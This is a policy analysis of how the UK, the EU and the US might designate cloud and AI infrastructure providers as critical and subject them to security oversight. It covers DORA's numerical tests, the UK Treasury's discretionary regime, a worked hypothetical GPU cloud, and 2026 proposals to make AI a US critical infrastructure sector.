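If a utility with a million customers spends $20 million on security equipment that lasts ten years, and its allowed return is 8 percent, it may recover $2 million of depreciation and $1.6 million of return in the first year, or $3.60 per customer. Because it can recover such costs unless the regulator considers them imprudent, a utility has little financial reason to resist an audit and may even welcome the equipment that auditors recommend. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company regulated this way can profit by buying too much equipment.

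A cloud provider has no approved tariff, so it pays for an audit out of profits or raises its prices. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, so those two can probably absorb the expense. A newer chip-rental company may not be able to. No regulator checks whether a price rise that a provider attributes to security reflects what it spent.

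### What competition authorities found

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. Yet the CMA found that less than 1 percent of customers change provider each year. Large customers often use several clouds but usually keep most of their spending with one.

Some customers stay because they are content, and many told the CMA that they value the quality and innovation. The CMA nevertheless concluded that competition was not working well. The sustained high returns support this conclusion, because customer satisfaction alone doesn't explain why rivals fail to compete those returns away. The CMA blamed several barriers. Providers charge customers egress fees to move data out of a cloud, which most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Services from different providers are hard to use together,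 and staff trained on one cloud often lack the skills for another.

Microsoft's licences add a different kind of barrier. Many companies need its Windows Server and database software wherever they run their systems, and Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for it than it charges its own cloud customers. However, the CMA found that discounts for committed spending do not harm competition in their current form, and that free credits for new customers do not harm it at present.

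Most of these barriers result from contracts and design decisions that a company can change. A rule can abolish a fee, whereas laying a second set of cables in a street would be expensive under any rule. Civo, a small British cloud company, abolished its egress fees without being ordered to, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

The CMA's inquiry recommended in July 2025 that its board prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS have "strategic market status", a designation under British competition law that would allow binding rules for each firm. In March 2026 the board instead chose to work with the two companies first and keep a formal investigation in reserve, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch, up from 60 days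 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for data moving between clouds that a customer uses side by side, to write both promises into contracts, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

The Tech Policy Press commentary *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* stresses that the commitments do not bind the companies and came three years after the inquiry began. Verdict cites a survey in which 71 percent of UK cloud providers called regulatory action urgent, though the respondents compete with the firms they want regulated. Customers can still enforce the contract terms themselves, but it is unclear whether they will, and the CMA said in March that the effect remained to be seen.

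The CMA reported that by October 2026 the companies had begun connecting their data centres to rivals, starting with Google, and had removed switching fees. It also said barriers remained, and agreed with both companies to work on how identity and access systems operate across clouds. Its next update is due in spring 2027. Separately, the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft for its business software, which would let the CMA act on the software's licences. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

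The EU has gone further towards designating the clouds themselves. Its Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Companies normally qualify by meeting thresholds for size and user numbers. AWS and Microsoft Azure miss those thresholds, but the law also allows designation after an investigation. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into each company, and a third into whether the act suits the cloud sector (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that both clouds are gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

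Switching costs were among the reasons, as they were in Britain. The Commission also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in buying decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choices, but expected that role to grow. The findings may differ because the market changed within the year, or because the authorities asked different customers.

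CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites two unnamed people as saying that, at the end of November 2026, officials were preparing to confirm the designations within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply with rules on interoperability, data portability and favouring their own products. AWS replied that competition in Europe is healthy and that the rules overlap with others. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growth. Google's worldwide share rose by three percentage points in a year, but it had at most 10 percent of either European market in the CMA's figures for 2024. AWS and Azure together have 55 percent of the European cloud market, according to Commission data cited in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

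Neither regime is meant to check security. A gatekeeper must let customers move their data, but that duty doesn't lead anyone to inspect its server rooms. The CMA said in March that it is for government to decide how resilient the market should be.

### Should AI providers become public utilities?

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a company controlling a lower layer of AI supply, such as chips or cloud services, can favour its own products in higher layers. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic and sells a competing model.

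Their remedies come from the law of railways, telephones and electricity. A non-discrimination rule would require a cloud company to serve rivals on the same terms as its own divisions. Structural separation would bar one company from operating in two layers. They also support a public option, meaning government-run computing power. None of these requires officials to set the price of a GPU-hour, and their case doesn't depend on the cloud being a natural monopoly in the strict sense. K. Sabeel Rahman, another American law professor, had similarly argued in *The New Utilities* (2018) that dependence on a private supplier of something essential is enough to justify utility-style duties.

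Opponents answer that the barriers competition authorities have found can be removed, so they don't justify permanent utility regulation. They worry most that regulation would protect the firms it covers. American regulators long let AT&T forbid its telephone customers to attach other companies' equipment, and ended the rule only in 1968. A licensed AI utility might likewise persuade its regulator that a new rival's machines were unsafe. Price control would also work poorly, because officials would have to approve hundreds of prices for products that change every year.

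Strict structural separation, which would bar a company from owning parts of two layers of the AI supply chain, could weaken competition by cutting off Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A non-discrimination rule seems easier to defend because it would leave those investments alone, but someone would have to check whether a provider gives outside customers the same terms as its own laboratory, which doesn't pay an ordinary bill.

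Governments can require security audits without resolving much of this dispute. Utility regulation consists of separate duties, and a government can adopt one without the others. A 1978 law ended US government control of air fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to inspect airlines. Those inspections did not depend on showing that airlines were natural monopolies.

### Dominance and criticality

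A company is dominant if it can charge more or offer less without losing many customers. It is critical if a service failure or security breach would seriously harm people.

British officials have assessed cloud providers for both market power and the risk of disruption, and reached different lists. The CMA found significant market power only at Microsoft and AWS. The Treasury's designations, in force since July 2026, also cover Google, with 5 to 10 percent of the European infrastructure market, and Oracle, with less. According to Verdict, the Treasury's reason was that a disruption at a major supplier could hit several financial firms at once, a risk that depends more on who the supplier's customers are than on how many it has.

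A company can be dominant without being critical. One firm might rent out nearly all the chips used to make advertising videos, and an outage would cost its customers money without endangering anyone.

Market power and the harm an outage would cause often go together. A provider with a large market share is more likely to have banks, hospitals and ministries among its customers, and the obstacles that keep them from leaving over price also keep them from leaving during an outage. Cheaper data transfer makes it easier to leave in both cases, because a bank that keeps a live copy of its database in a second cloud pays to send every change there.

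The remedies can also conflict. The CMA wants identity systems to work more smoothly between clouds, so that customers can combine them. But if a login for one cloud also works on another, a stolen key like the one in the 2023 Microsoft breach may give an attacker access to more systems. Careful design can limit that risk, but a competition authority has no particular expertise in judging whether the design is sound.

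A competitive cloud market could still contain critical providers. Ten cloud companies with equal market shares would score 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, but every hospital in a country might still use the same one. Market shares are a reasonable guide to which companies a regulator should look at first. To decide which of them are critical, the regulator needs to know which essential services run on each provider and how long each service would take to move elsewhere. It has to collect most of that information from the providers' customers.

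## How regulators decide which firms are critical

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already designate some technology suppliers as critical. The EU authorities apply numerical tests to records that banks and other financial firms file each year. The UK Treasury judges for itself whether a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. Lawmakers can also cover every data centre above a certain size without deciding case by case, as a British cyber security bill would. A small but important AI provider could face duties under one of these tests but not the others.

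### The EU procedure under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms, and it lets EU authorities oversee the suppliers of information and communication technology on which those firms depend. The European Banking Authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority jointly decide which suppliers to oversee.

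Regulators rely on information from the providers' customers. Each financial firm keeps a register of all its ICT contracts and reports it to its regulator every year, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. National regulators passed the first registers on to the three agencies in 2025, according to Linklaters' *DORA designating critical ICT third party service providers*. In the register, a firm marks which contracts support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose loss would seriously damage its finances or interrupt its services. It also grades how hard each of those suppliers would be to replace.

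The agencies then work through two stages, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out. In the first stage, a supplier has to pass every one of these tests, and only services that support critical or important functions count:

- In at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, it serves 10 percent or more of the firms, and those customers hold 10 percent or more of the category's assets.
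- Its customers include one bank of global systemic importance, or three banks that matter to a national financial system, or one such national bank with an importance score above 3,000. The scores of all the banks in a country add up to 10,000.
- Its customers also include one systemic exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three other systemic firms that are not banks.
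- In at least one category, 10 percent or more of all firms have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or 10 percent or more would find it very hard to move.

The number of customers a supplier needs to reach the 10 percent thresholds depends on the size of the category. In a category with ten members or fewer, a single customer meets the test on customer numbers. The EU has thousands of banks, so a supplier needs hundreds of bank customers to qualify through that category. The last test is stricter than it looks, because it divides the number of locked-in customers by all the firms in the category. If a supplier serves 12 percent of banks and nobody else, at least five in six of its customers must be locked in for it to pass.

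In the second stage, the agencies use judgement rather than fixed numerical thresholds. They consider how badly a loss of service would disrupt customers, how far the supplier relies on the same subcontractors, whether the systemic customers depend on one another, and whether the service is critical to their work. They also consider whether real alternatives exist, given the supplier's market share and any proprietary technology.

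Article 31 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), governs the rest of the procedure. The agencies assess a corporate group as a whole, so a supplier gains nothing by dividing its bank customers among subsidiaries. One agency, the lead overseer, tells the supplier the result, and the supplier has six weeks to send a reasoned objection. The overseer may then request more information. If the agencies designate the supplier as critical, oversight starts within a month of the final notice, and the supplier must tell its financial customers about the designation.

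Some suppliers are exempt however important they are, including financial firms that provide ICT services to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own group, and suppliers that work in a single member state for customers active only there. A company whose failure would stop every savings bank in one country could therefore stay off the EU list if none of those banks operates abroad, leaving the national regulator to deal with it.

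The agencies published their first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) gives only the legal names of the 19 firms, so outsiders can't see which tests a firm passed narrowly. The grouping below is by the firms' main business.

| Type | Firms on the EU list |
|---|---|
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
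| Telecoms and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Business software | SAP |

Trade publications classify some of the designated firms differently. For example, The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* groups Colt with the data-centre operators, while RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* describes Colt's business as network and connectivity. InterXion belongs to Digital Realty, so the list includes both of the large data-centre companies that lease space to hyperscalers. It includes no specialist GPU cloud and no company whose main business is AI models.

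DORA requires the agencies to update the list every year. On 2 December 2026, Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* still described the 19 firms named in 2025 and did not mention a second list.

### The UK test

Under the *Critical third parties* chapter of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the UK Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The act sets no percentage thresholds and doesn't mention substitutability, though nothing in it stops officials from considering how quickly customers could switch suppliers.

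In practice, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority begin the search for critical suppliers. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) groups their criteria under concentration, materiality and "other relevant factors". The regulators recommend a supplier to the Treasury, which can also designate one without a recommendation.

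HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) describes how the Treasury handles a recommendation to designate a supplier. If officials see merit in the recommendation, they write to the supplier, which usually gets three months to respond. The Treasury generally decides within another three months. It makes the designation by regulations that Parliament neither debates nor approves. The Treasury designates a legal entity but tells the firm which of its services are material. The regulators can review those services and recommend removing a firm from the regime.

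The first designations took much longer than six months, mostly because the government had to create the regime. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk from cloud providers since 2018, and in 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few suppliers could endanger financial stability. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

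The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. The Treasury told the committee in a letter, quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, that they were the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. It added that designation implies no judgement on the quality or security of a provider's services.

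On 17 November 2026 the Treasury designated five more firms as critical third parties: BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. This brought the total to nine, and the government expects the number to remain small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list because other financial institutions use its investment-management platform, Aladdin. Form3 processes payments, and its system runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. A supplier can therefore be well prepared for an outage and still be critical.

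The only companies on both the EU and UK lists are the four cloud companies and Bloomberg. The UK list has none of the consultancies, telecoms companies or data-centre landlords on the EU list. BlackRock may be absent from the EU list because DORA exempts financial firms that serve other financial firms, an exemption the British law lacks. The Treasury's broader discretion lets it designate such a firm, but suppliers in the UK have no numerical threshold for judging how close they are to designation, whereas a supplier in the EU can estimate this if it knows its customers well.

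### Thresholds based on size

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would bring data centres under existing cyber security regulations. Those regulations already apply to cloud services and to operators in energy, transport, water and health. A briefing published by Mondaq in the second half of 2026, after that summer's disclosures of AI hacking incidents, still described it as a bill. The briefing gives two thresholds, both measured by the electrical power that a site can supply to its computers:

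- 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other organisations
- 10 megawatts for one that a company runs solely for its own needs

An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1 megawatt is enough for roughly 100 servers, or 800 chips. A site that size is tiny for AI training. Many ordinary commercial data centres exceed 1 megawatt, so the bill would cover most of the professional market and leave out small server rooms.

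The operator of a data centre above the threshold would register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, within three months of the provisions taking effect. It would have little to contest, since it can check its own electrical load. But load is a poor measure of harm. The threshold would cover a 3-megawatt site that renders advertising videos but exclude a 0.8-megawatt site that runs an ambulance dispatch system.

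The bill's thresholds are simple to apply but miss some firms. The bill partly remedies this by letting regulators designate "critical suppliers" case by case. Regulators could name a company that supplies a regulated organisation, such as a specialist in cooling or power equipment for data centres, even if it falls outside the thresholds. The bill also risks regulating some firms twice. Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude data centres that a cloud company runs only to deliver cloud services, because the existing rules already cover those services.

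Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong also combine categories with official decisions. Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, a data storage or processing service can count as critical because of its customers, for example when it handles important data for the government or for the operator of other critical infrastructure. A 2024 amendment to Singapore's Cybersecurity Act allows a commissioner to designate major cloud and data-centre providers if losing their service could disrupt many organisations there. Hong Kong's ordinance on critical computer systems took effect in January 2026 and lets authorities designate operators in eight sectors, including information technology and banking. Hong Kong keeps the names of its designated operators secret, as Australia does for the assets it considers most important. This keeps attackers from getting a list of targets, but it also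 means customers can't find out whether their suppliers are supervised.

### The 2019 request to the US Treasury

In August 2019, well before the UK passed its law, two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council to consider designating AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as systemically important financial market utilities. They made the request in a letter to Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who chaired the council, a group of regulators. A month earlier, the bank Capital One had disclosed that an intruder had taken the data of about 100 million people in the United States from systems it ran on AWS.

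The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate financial market utilities as systemically important under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in 2012 it designated eight, most of them clearing houses and payment systems. But the act defines a financial market utility as an operator of a system for transferring, clearing or settling payments, securities or other transactions among financial institutions. A cloud company may rent computers to a clearing house without settling any transactions. To designate a cloud company, the council would have had to stretch the definition, and the company could have challenged the decision in court.

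The council never designated a cloud provider. In 2023 the Treasury published a report on cloud use in finance that warned about concentration and proposed closer cooperation among regulators. Bank regulators already had some power to examine banks' suppliers, which made a designation seem less urgent. The EU and UK avoided the problem of definition by creating new legal categories for suppliers, which took years. The United States also designates whole sectors as critical infrastructure, using a test that doesn't identify individual firms.

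### A GPU cloud under each test

Imagine a GPU cloud with 1 percent of the European cloud market. It hosts AI models that banks use to screen payments for fraud, and when the models are unavailable, the banks have to hold suspicious payments until staff can check them. Of the EU's 5,000 banks, 650 use this cloud. They hold 40 percent of all bank assets and include one global systemically important bank. Two systemic insurers also use the cloud, but no exchange or clearing house does. All figures in this example are invented.

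Under DORA, the cloud provider easily passes the test on reach. It serves 13 percent of banks, and their share of assets is four times the threshold. Its one global bank is enough to pass the test on systemic banks. But the provider fails the test on other systemic firms, because it serves no exchange or clearing house and only two systemic insurers, one fewer than required. A supplier must pass every first-stage test, so the EU agencies can't move it to the second stage. If a single systemic exchange bought the same service to screen for market abuse, the provider would pass, even though the banks would be no more dependent on it than before.

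The result of the substitutability test depends on how the agencies count banks. The Commission's formula counts those for which no alternative "has the required capacity", but it doesn't specify whether to count them one at a time or together. Suppose that 300 of the 650 banks would find it very hard to move, and that rival GPU clouds have enough spare chips for only 100 of the 650. The 300 banks make up 6 percent of all EU banks, which is too few to meet the test. Each of the 650 could truthfully report that another supplier has room for it, so the share of banks with no alternative is zero if they are counted one at a time. But if the cloud failed and they all tried to move at once, 550 banks, or 11 percent of the EU total, would find no room, which is enough to meet the test.

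The collective count seems closer to the purpose of the law, since a provider's failure would send all its customers looking for chips on the same day. The agencies may use data besides the registers, so they could estimate spare capacity themselves. Data from the banks alone would not be enough, because no bank knows how many others would be competing for the same chips.

If this cloud served British banks to a similar extent, the UK Treasury could designate it even without an exchange among its customers. Officials would have to decide whether a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. It probably wouldn't if banks could return to an older fraud filter within hours, but the case for designation would be strong if millions of wage payments would be stuck for three days. Reasonable officials could disagree, and their answer would depend on how well the banks had rehearsed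 a fallback.

Under the British bill, coverage would depend on who runs the data centre. A GPU cloud provider that operates its own 3-megawatt site in Britain would be covered, whoever its customers are. If it rents space in another company's data centre, the landlord would bear the data-centre duties, although the regulations on cloud services may still apply to the provider. The power to name critical suppliers might not cover a provider that serves banks, because it applies to suppliers of organisations under the cyber security regulations, and banks fall under financial rules instead.

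| Test | Result for the GPU cloud | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Not selected | It has 1 percent of the cloud market |
| DORA, first stage | Not selected | It is one systemic insurer or one exchange short |
| UK critical third party | Could be selected | How long banks could manage without it |
| UK bill, 1-megawatt line | Selected if it runs its own site | Who operates the data centre |
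| US financial market utility | Not selected | It doesn't transfer or settle payments |

These tests would mostly give the same result for a larger provider. AWS far exceeds the numerical thresholds, and the Treasury could easily see what its failure would do. The choice of test matters most for younger companies with a few important uses, such as many AI infrastructure providers.

### Avoiding the thresholds

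A firm could try to avoid designation under DORA by refusing new banks once it reaches 9 percent of the category, or by turning away the one exchange that would make it meet the first-stage criteria. It could also sell through software companies, so that its name appears in fewer bank contracts. The Commission's regulation addresses this tactic by requiring the agencies to assess subcontractors too, but they can only count subcontractors that appear in their data.

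The label "critical or important" is probably the weakest point, because each financial firm applies it to its own contracts. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, contracts for such functions carry extra obligations, including participation in realistic attack tests and stricter terms on subcontractors. A bank and its supplier may therefore both prefer not to label a fraud model this way. If a quarter of the 650 banks in the example left the label off, only about 490 would count, or 9.8 percent of EU banks, which is just below the threshold.

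Companies could use simpler tactics to avoid size thresholds. A company could build two 0.9-megawatt sites instead of one 1.8-megawatt site, if the final rules count each site separately. A company with 9 megawatts could claim that its data centre serves only its own needs. That claim would be doubtful if the company used the site to run a model and sold the answers to outside customers, and the regulations would have to specify how to treat such cases.

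The Treasury's test is harder for a company to avoid by adjusting its figures, but the company can still try to persuade officials during the three months allowed for representations. The public sees the decision but usually little of the discussion that led to it.

There is little sign that large suppliers are trying to avoid designation. All four cloud companies publicly accepted their UK designations, and Marc Andries, who directs the EU agencies' joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining. One reason may be commercial. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* notes that designated suppliers may tell customers that direct supervision already gives them some assurance, and then offer them less control. A smaller company might see designation as proof that it belongs among the major providers.

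DORA lets an unlisted supplier apply to be designated, and the agencies have six months to decide. It is unclear how much this would help the GPU cloud in the example, because a recital describes the route as a way in for suppliers that the criteria don't catch automatically, while the article refers back to the ordinary criteria.

### Missing data

Banks can report the suppliers they pay but may know little about those suppliers' own suppliers. In the example, a bank might buy fraud screening from a software company, which calls a model from a developer, which rents chips from the GPU cloud. If the software company doesn't disclose the whole chain, 650 banks could depend on the same machines without any register showing it. According to Mondaq's account of ESMA's programme, a register that understates a firm's dependencies gives the supervisor a false picture of the firm's risk.

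On the day the EU agencies published their list, Cloudflare, which many websites use to deliver pages and block attacks, had an outage lasting several hours that interrupted ChatGPT and X, among others. Cloudflare was not on the list. Its absence doesn't prove that the agencies made a mistake, because an outage can affect many websites without stopping a bank's critical functions. But Morgan Lewis says that some unlisted suppliers arguably meet the criteria, and that regulators could watch companies further down the chain by examining designated suppliers' subcontracting. That would work only for companies that a designated supplier uses.

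The UK regulators have had less systematic data. They will start to receive standard reports on financial firms' outside suppliers on 18 March 2027, and HSF Kramer expects these reports to help them identify later candidates. The Treasury chose its first nine firms without these reports, which will be the regime's main source of comparable information. This probably made no difference for the cloud companies, since officials already knew that banks relied on them. Officials could much more easily have missed a GPU cloud two contracts away from the banks.

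Both regimes also count only financial customers. A provider that hosts models for half of Europe's hospitals and no banks would meet none of DORA's criteria, and the UK Treasury could designate it only if its failure threatened the financial system. Neither procedure took account of patients waiting for prescriptions during the Microsoft outage of November 2026. A government that wants to designate AI infrastructure for its importance to the whole economy would also need registers from hospitals, utilities and public agencies. Few of them keep such records, and small hospitals would struggle with the paperwork.

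Providers could supply some of the missing information. A cloud company knows its direct customers and could report when it signs its hundredth bank or tenth hospital. But it often can't tell what a customer's software does or who uses that software, so regulators would also need reports from customers.

### Firms that become critical between reviews

A yearly list can be well out of date. Under the Commission's regulation, the EU agencies use the latest data they have during the assessment year, or data they received by the end of the year before. Suppose the GPU cloud signs up its 650 banks and an exchange in January 2027, and the agencies base their 2027 assessment on registers of contracts at the end of 2026. They would miss the cloud that year. Its contracts would first appear in the registers for the end of 2027, and it might join the list in November 2028. Oversight could begin up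 to a month later, almost two years after the banks became dependent.

AI infrastructure can change a great deal in that time. SpaceX, for example, quickly entered Synergy's top ten, although its customers were chiefly AI developers, not banks. The UK's rolling process suits such a market better because the Treasury can name a firm at any time and expects to take about six months after a recommendation, though someone still has to notice the firm first.

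Until regulators designate a supplier as critical, they mostly have to influence it through its customers. In July 2026 the EU agencies issued a statement on the risks of frontier AI models. It sets out what supervisors expect of banks and other financial firms but places no new legal duties on the companies that supply the models. A large bank can write those expectations into its contract with a GPU cloud, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

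Regulators could shorten the delay by counting signed contracts that have not yet started, or by designating a firm provisionally while they check the data. Provisional designation would impose costs on some firms that turned out not to be critical, so it would need a short time limit and a quick way to remove it. The EU has an early opportunity to change its criteria through a scheduled review. In 2027 the Commission will ask the agencies for advice on how DORA selects critical suppliers. The review should look closely at the rule that a supplier needs systemic customers outside banking, because it could exclude a company on which hundreds of banks depend.

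## Declaring AI a critical infrastructure sector in the United States

The EU and the UK designate individual suppliers, while the United States mostly designates whole industries. In 2026 two Washington groups proposed adding AI to the American list of critical infrastructure sectors. Designation would give AI companies a lead agency in the federal government, free security services and better access to threat intelligence, but it would not by itself require any of them to undergo an audit.

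### The legal definition and the 16 sectors

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital to the country that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition dates from 2001 and applies to individual systems and assets, so a data centre can meet it even though AI is not a designated sector.

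The government divides the work of protecting critical infrastructure by sector. President Biden confirmed the current 16 sectors in April 2024 in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). They are chemicals, commercial facilities such as stadiums and shopping centres, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water.

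Each sector has at least one lead agency, officially called its "sector risk management agency". The Treasury leads for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), leads for eight sectors, including information technology. A lead agency assesses the sector's risks, serves as the industry's daily contact in government, passes on information and helps when something goes wrong.

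Leading a critical infrastructure sector does not give an agency the power to regulate it. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cyber security when they inspect public water systems. Three states sued, a federal appeals court blocked the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Electricity companies face binding security standards, but these come from a 2005 energy law. Chemicals stayed on the list of critical sectors even after Congress let the inspection programme for chemical plants lapse in July 2023.

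NSM-22 directs agencies to use their existing powers and to ask Congress for more where those fall short. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), one of the two proposals, overstates the memorandum's effect by crediting it with giving lead agencies authority to set minimum security requirements.

### What a designation would bring

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists the benefits of designation, many of them free: help with responding to incidents and keeping operations running, security software, access to a federal network-monitoring programme, and threat intelligence tailored to the recipient. Designation also affects which industries agencies help first when resources are short.

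The main new duty would be to report incidents. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA had not finished the detailed rules by June 2026. Its 2024 draft already covers most organisations above small-business size in any of the 16 existing sectors, although both proposals present designation as the way to bring AI under the law. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would almost certainly have to report as part of the information technology sector. Designation would make more difference to a GPU cloud or model developer that could dispute whether it belongs to any existing sector.

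The 2022 reporting law grew out of a proposal by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to devise a cyber strategy. The commission suggested that companies running critical infrastructure report their cyber incidents in return for government help and protection from some lawsuits. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* describes the dispute that followed in the House of Representatives, where Republican John Katko wanted voluntary reporting and Democrats Jim Langevin and Yvette Clarke wanted it to be mandatory. The law made reporting mandatory. In exchange, nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report, and regulators generally can't use the report itself to punish the company.

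Voluntary sharing depends on a separate 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical information about attacks with the government or one another. Congress let it lapse in September 2025, then revived it only until 30 September 2026. Without that protection, a cloud company that spots an attacker on a customer's machines has to ask its lawyers whether warning a rival could lead to a privacy or antitrust claim. The American Security Project wants a permanent replacement, which Congress could pass without declaring AI a critical infrastructure sector.

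Designation would connect AI companies to a system that has also weakened. In 2025 DHS abolished the framework under which companies and officials worked together on infrastructure security, which angered many operators. The department proposed a replacement in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

### The two proposals of 2026

ARI wants the president to designate a broad AI sector, made up of organisations and facilities whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. The sector would include model developers, data centres, chip designers, chip factories, the platforms that deliver AI to customers, and fibre links and on-site power plants built for AI data centres. The American Security Project's proposal covers only AI data centres.

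| | ARI, August 2026 | American Security Project, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, computing, chips and delivery platforms | Large AI data centres |
| Legal step | New presidential memorandum | Amend or replace NSM-22 |
| Lead agency | Left open in the paper, though one of its authors prefers CISA | CISA |
| Security baselines | Guidance first, then "enforceable" standards | Minimum standards published by CISA with the standards institute NIST |
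| Incident reports | Mandatory under the 2022 law | Mandatory under the 2022 law |

The American Security Project takes its size threshold from a July 2025 executive order on building permits, which covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. That is a hundred times the lower threshold in the British bill, and enough to power up to about 80,000 H100 chips. The 100-megawatt threshold would exclude the GPU cloud in the earlier example, which has a 3-megawatt site, however many banks relied on it.

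ARI comes closer to proposing mandatory audits. It suggests that Congress direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres, find their weaknesses and work with companies on enforceable standards. The task force's audit sounds like a survey of the industry to prepare for rules, since ARI doesn't propose regular audits of named firms. ARI also doesn't say whether companies could refuse to admit the auditors or who would punish those that broke the standards.

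The American Security Project would have CISA vary its standards according to how sensitive a site's work is, how large the site is, and how far it shares power and water supplies with others. It specifies no penalty for failing to meet them. It notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to AI data centres, but publishing a standard would not create such a rule. Regulators would have to make the standard binding, or customers would have to write it into their contracts.

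The proposals also differ in purpose. Much of the American Security Project's paper concerns power shortages and slow permits, and it calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI computing by 2030, compared with $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. For some supporters, then, designation is partly a way to build data centres faster.

### CISA's four-part test

A 2021 law told DHS to review the list of sectors. CISA responded with a framework for judging candidates, under which a new sector should meet four conditions:

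- Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

The framework is advisory, so the president can ignore it. ARI applies it and concludes that AI qualifies as a critical infrastructure sector. The case is strong on some of the framework's conditions and doubtful on others.

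Whether AI provides common functions depends on how the sector is defined. A chip factory, a research laboratory and a data centre all contribute to AI, but they have different owners, risks and regulators. Hyperscalers also run AI chips and ordinary servers at the same sites, so ARI's "primary purpose" test would require classifying buildings one by one. The American Security Project's narrower sector is more coherent, but it leaves out the developers whose models other software depends on.

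The evidence of debilitating harm is stronger for cloud services than for AI alone. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. The American Security Project counts more than 440 public-sector uses in which AI output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. These figures measure how much people use AI, not how well an agency would manage without it for a day or a month.

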